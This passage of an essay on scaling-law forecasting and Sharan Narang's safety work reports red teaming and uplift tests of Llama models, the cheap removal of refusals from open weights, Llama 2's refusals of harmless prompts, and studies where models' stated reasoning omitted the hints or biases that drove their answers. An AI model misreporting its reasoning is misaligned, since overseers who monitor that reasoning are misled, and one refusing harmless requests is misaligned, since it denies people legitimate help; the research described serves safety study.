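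The direction of the argument is right, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of measure and curve. By one of Thompson and colleagues' measures, compute rises as the 9th power of performance, and by another as roughly the 14th. Improving the error by a factor of 2.3 then takes either 1,800 or 116,000 times the compute, and their projection matches the larger number. An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well and gave a cost of 10^19 dollars. The 2019 projection had reached the same 5% target from a worse starting point with 81 times the data and a model 12 times larger, or roughly a thousand times the compute. Thompson and colleagues pooled models whose designers had mostly not tried to economize on compute, whereas the 2017 curves used the best model size for each amount of data.

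They also underestimated how much companies would pay. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. According to New York Times figures relayed in Parekh's *AI* (2026), OpenAI's training runs grew from 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

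There are now specific reasons to expect a slowdown. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading labs have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects that they won't be able to keep increasing their share beyond the next few years. After that, faster growth would need even more capital spending, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the trend toward longer runs will reach this limit around 2027. A forecast that the fivefold rate will continue into the 2030s therefore needs more support than the past trend.

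### Whether a lower loss brings predictable abilities

People care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and Kaplan's team had already warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in a model's abilities.

Narang and his PaLM co-authors tested this in 2022 on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. Google had trained versions of PaLM with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. For each of about 150 tasks, the team drew a straight line through the scores of the two smaller models, with size on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to 540 billion. They called an improvement discontinuous if the largest model scored more than 10 percentage points above the line. It did so on 25% of the tasks, and on 15% the gap was more than 20 points. A line through two points is a crude forecast, and some of the gaps must be noise. Still,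 someone who had seen only the smaller models would have badly underestimated the largest one on many tasks.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers shoots up from 3% to 17% to 59%. They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

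This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, since a program with one wrong token may not run. It also suggests that forecasters would do better to predict a measure that changes smoothly and then convert it into a score.

In 2024, Meta forecast how accurately its largest Llama 3 model would answer the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The team first trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOPs and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family. They used the line to predict the loss of the largest model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The forecast spanned a 3,800-fold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

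That is an impressive result for a single benchmark, but the test was easier than it sounds. The S-curve was fitted partly to the Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small ones, so it was extrapolated less far than the line. The flagship model was also near the top of the curve, where even a large error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy.

Forecasts for other tasks have done worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores jumped, fell or varied erratically, and small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend. *Scaling laws literature review* suggests that pretraining loss predicts performance fairly well on tasks that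 resemble the pretraining text, but poorly on tasks that differ substantially from it.

### Whether pretraining compute is the right input

Two papers that Narang co-wrote in 2022 show how much a trained model can still improve. In the self-consistency paper, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had PaLM answer each maths problem many times, with different reasoning each time, and took the most common final answer. This raised the 540-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. The method requires more computation when the model is used, because 40 attempts take about 40 times as much as one.

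The second method, Flan, uses less compute. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks written as instructions, which raised its average score on held-out benchmarks by 9.4 percentage points. The fine-tuning took 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. By Kaplan's law, adding that much compute to pretraining would have lowered the loss by about 0.01%. Part of the gain probably came from drawing out what the model had already learned, but a forecast of test scores has to include the whole gain.

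Since 2024, reinforcement learning has made this a much bigger problem for forecasters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which grew a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, to heavy reinforcement learning on top of an existing model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on reinforcement learning.

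The effect shows up clearly in a recent exchange between the two largest American labs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of how advanced models are, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability scored on an Anthropic index:

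| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss but ranks third of four in ability. o1 and o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Counting all training compute, not only pretraining, solves just part of the problem. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOPs, including reinforcement learning. That is about a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Better methods probably explain the difference, and their effects are hard to extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence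 explosion?*, notes that many of them help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, the 2017 advice to compare designs on small datasets would miss some of the most valuable ideas.

### Putting a date on it

The best-known forecast to combine these assumptions is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that compute, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

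Cotra's forecast uses scaling laws at one step, to estimate how much data the model needs. She based the model's size on estimates of how much computation a human brain does, then assumed that data grow as parameters to the power 0.8. A model a thousand times larger would then need 250 times the data. Under Chinchilla's rule it would need 1,000 times the data. With the 2017 exponent for word models, data grow faster than parameters, and the same model would need about 26,000 times the data.

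If compute grows fivefold each year, replacing Cotra's exponent with Chinchilla's delays the result by less than a year, and replacing it with the 2017 exponent delays it by about three years. Her biological anchors range from the computation in one human childhood, about 10^24 FLOPs, to that in all of evolution, about 10^41, so the date depends mostly on which anchor one believes, and learning curves can't show which is right.

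METR, an organization that tests AI models, extrapolates ability directly, without using loss or compute. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025, when METR reported that it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

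This approach avoids the weakest steps in the longer argument, because a time horizon reflects reinforcement learning and better methods as well as pretraining. But the trend has not been steady. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling from March 2025 would have given a time horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. Epoch AI finds a similar change of pace in its own index of abilities, which has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, and links it to the arrival of reasoning models.

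The forecast depends heavily on the doubling rate. Starting from 27 hours, models' time horizon reaches a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months and around June 2028 if it doubles every seven. Neither extrapolation includes compute, so if growth in chips stalls or training runs stop getting longer in 2027, a forecaster who extrapolates time horizons will find out only when new models fall below the trend.

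## What Narang and his co-authors have said about safety and open release

Narang has said very little in public about the risks of AI. His 2017 interviews were about hardware. In July of that year he discussed DeepBench, how Baidu bought its chips and where the chip market was heading on the podcast ARCHITECHT AI and Robot Show (2017). The three hosts talked about the pros and cons of automation in the same episode, but among themselves in a news segment. Narang seems not to have given a view on AI timelines or regulation in any talk, interview or post, which isn't evidence that he holds any particular opinion.

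Narang came closest to a personal statement on risk in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, an April 2022 post announcing the model (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). In a paragraph headed "Ethical Considerations", he and Chowdhery wrote that developers should document the risks of models trained on web text, that a general analysis is not enough because harms depend on the field and the task, and that researchers were still working on guardrails against malicious use. These points are fairly standard, and two other colleagues helped write the post, so it is weak evidence of Narang's own views.

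The post did not include the test results, which Narang and dozens of co-authors reported in the PaLM paper. They found that toxic prompts made toxic continuations more likely, and that PaLM's output could repeat stereotypes, such as linking Muslims with terrorism and violence.

Narang's other work on safety is also joint, and a paper with more authors is weaker evidence about him. He was joint lead and contact author of a six-author 2020 paper on models that explain their answers. The Llama 2 paper has 68 authors, and the Llama 3 paper has hundreds.

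### Teaching a model to explain its answers

Neural networks are often accurate, but it is hard to find out why they gave a particular answer. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tried asking the model for an explanation, as people ask each other. They fine-tuned T5, a text-to-text model, on examples with the word "explain" in front of the input. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Other examples left out "explain" and had only the answer as their target, so the model could learn from both kinds of data without any change to its design or loss function.

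They tested the 11-billion-parameter version on four datasets. For each one, five paid raters judged 100 explanations, and an explanation passed if most raters thought it supported the answer. The raters also judged explanations people had written for the same datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Human explanations that passed | WT5 explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 78% | 90% |
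| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 16% | 30% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 99% | 94% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer correct, given a passage? | 51% | 50% |

For the first two datasets the model wrote its explanations freely, and for the other two it copied supporting phrases from the input. Its explanations did about as well as the human ones or better, though the human ones in CoS-E were very poor. In one example from that dataset, the question was what one fills with ink to print, the answer was "printer", and the explanation was "health complications".

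The model could learn to write explanations from few examples. With only 100 human explanations from e-SNLI to learn from, it still wrote explanations that resembled the human ones more closely than the previous best system's did. Learning to copy phrases took more training data, and on film reviews the score fell almost to zero with 100 annotated examples. After training on e-SNLI, the model could also explain its answers for a more varied set of sentence pairs, and 82% of those explanations passed.

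None of this shows that the explanations describe how the model reached its answers. WT5 writes one token at a time and gives the answer first, so the answer is already fixed when the explanation begins. The model was trained to imitate human explanations, and the raters judged only whether an explanation supported the answer. Suppose the model had learned that reviews mentioning a certain actor are usually negative. It could label a review negative for that reason and then cite the bad acting, and the raters would have approved the explanation. Narang and his co-authors acknowledged in their conclusion that "the model could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

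Later work supports their caution. *FiD-Ex* (2020), which cites WT5, warns that models of this type can fabricate reasons even for wrong answers. Putting the reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified it in their step-by-step reasoning but almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning therefore can't assume that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

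### Safety tuning for Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in a plain pretrained version and a chat version. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the safety work in detail in *Llama 2*. Narang was one of the project's leaders, but the paper doesn't list him among the organizers of the red team, which tried to make the model misbehave, and the credits don't show which safety decisions were his.

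The team chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. They argued that a model that has seen such text is better at recognizing hate speech and needs fewer examples during safety tuning, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. The chat version then went through three kinds of safety training:

1. **Imitation.** Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might produce unsafe answers, along with a safe answer to each. The model learned to imitate the safe answers.
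2. **Human feedback.** Annotators wrote more such prompts, compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. Further training then made the chat model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.
3. **Context distillation.** The model answered a risky prompt with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" placed in front. It then trained on that answer without the instruction, so that it would behave the same way unprompted. The team kept the new answer only when the reward model preferred it to the original.

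After fine-tuning, the share of toxic output from the 70-billion-parameter model on a standard test fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. When the team increased the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, safety improved greatly and helpfulness stayed level. But they measured both with their own reward models, which is weaker evidence than independent ratings. More safety data also led the model to refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare for ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common for 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

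More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. At first, each tester found about 1.8 prompts an hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model break the rules. After several rounds of testing and retraining, this fell to 0.45. The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues describe the findings as "marginal". The testers assessed only answers in English.

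For the final comparison, raters read the answers of several chat models to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2's chat models violated the content standards about as often as the others or less often. ChatGPT and Falcon came next, followed by MPT and Vicuna. Falcon did well partly because its answers were often only a sentence or two long, so they were less likely to include anything unsafe. Touvron and colleagues warned that the standards probably favored their own models, so the ranking isn't strong evidence that Llama 2 was safer than ChatGPT.

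The team held back the 34-billion-parameter model because they had too little time to red-team it. They released the smaller models and the larger 70-billion-parameter one, so they had not judged a model of that size too dangerous.

### Testing whether Llama 3 helps attackers

By 2024 Meta was also measuring uplift, which is how much more able someone is to do harm with a model than without it. Uplift tests measure the risk better than counting bad answers, because much of what a model might tell an attacker is already on the internet.

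To test whether Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model helps people carry out cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. They first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group completed significantly more of the attack with the model. Everyone used the model on the second attempt, after some practice, which should have made it look more useful than it was. But with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

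Pairs of participants spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. Some used only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and chance of success. The plans written with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, and Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

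The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that, as far as it could tell, Meta ran these tests only on the version with safety training. That is a serious weakness if the model refused to help with parts of the task, because the tests would have measured its refusals as well as its abilities. An attacker who downloads the model can remove the refusals first. The group put the cost of removing them from Llama 2 at $200.

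A larger study in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people's practical skills. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly. Because so few people finished in either group, the study could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

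The two results are reasonably consistent, since Llama 3 did not clearly improve people's plans and stronger models a year later did not clearly improve novices' laboratory work. But they cover different steps, and Hong and colleagues did not test people with scientific training. Anthropic was more cautious about models of the same period. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. This precaution was not a finding of uplift, so it does not contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but much less so about skilled people or the stronger models released since.

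### The argument over open weights

Touvron and colleagues argued that openly releasing language models, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Their main safety argument was that many more people could then find and fix problems. Companies usually keep the details of their fine-tuning private, which makes it hard for outside researchers to reproduce or improve it. The team also wanted small businesses to have access, and pointed out that others would not have to repeat the training, which had taken 3.3 million GPU hours. A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team hoped that releasing their largest model would lead to more research and "accelerate a responsible path" to artificial general intelligence.

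Interconnects' *Llama 2* pointed out at the time that the model was not truly open source. Anyone could download the parameters, but the license prohibited some uses and Meta did not publish the training data.

Even so, access to a model's parameters lets outside researchers run experiments that they couldn't run through a chat window. Touvron and colleagues had tested Llama 2 for bias by examining the text it wrote. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. They found that a user's gender, race and social status could affect this representation even when the models' answers showed no difference between groups. Changing the representation directly also changed how the models answered questions and made hiring decisions, so a hidden bias of this kind could affect people in situations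 that the usual tests miss.

The same access lets people avoid the safeguards. They can train the chat version to stop refusing requests, or start from the pretrained version, which Meta released without safety tuning. Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter for unsafe prompts and answers, works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. Meta's acceptable-use policy forbids harmful uses but can't block them.

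An open release is also permanent, because Meta can't delete the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic could put new restrictions on Claude Opus 4 because people use it through the company's own service. An uplift test is therefore especially important before an open release. It is also harder to do well, because people may find better ways to use a model long after the test, as researchers did with PaLM on maths problems.

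The research benefits of open release probably outweigh the risks for a model that gives attackers little help. The condition "when done safely" is much harder to meet if the model might help them substantially, because tuning it to refuse will not stop a determined user. Meta has moved some way towards this view. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This leaves Meta free to decide case by case, so the arguments in the Llama papers are not a reliable guide to its release policy in late 2026.
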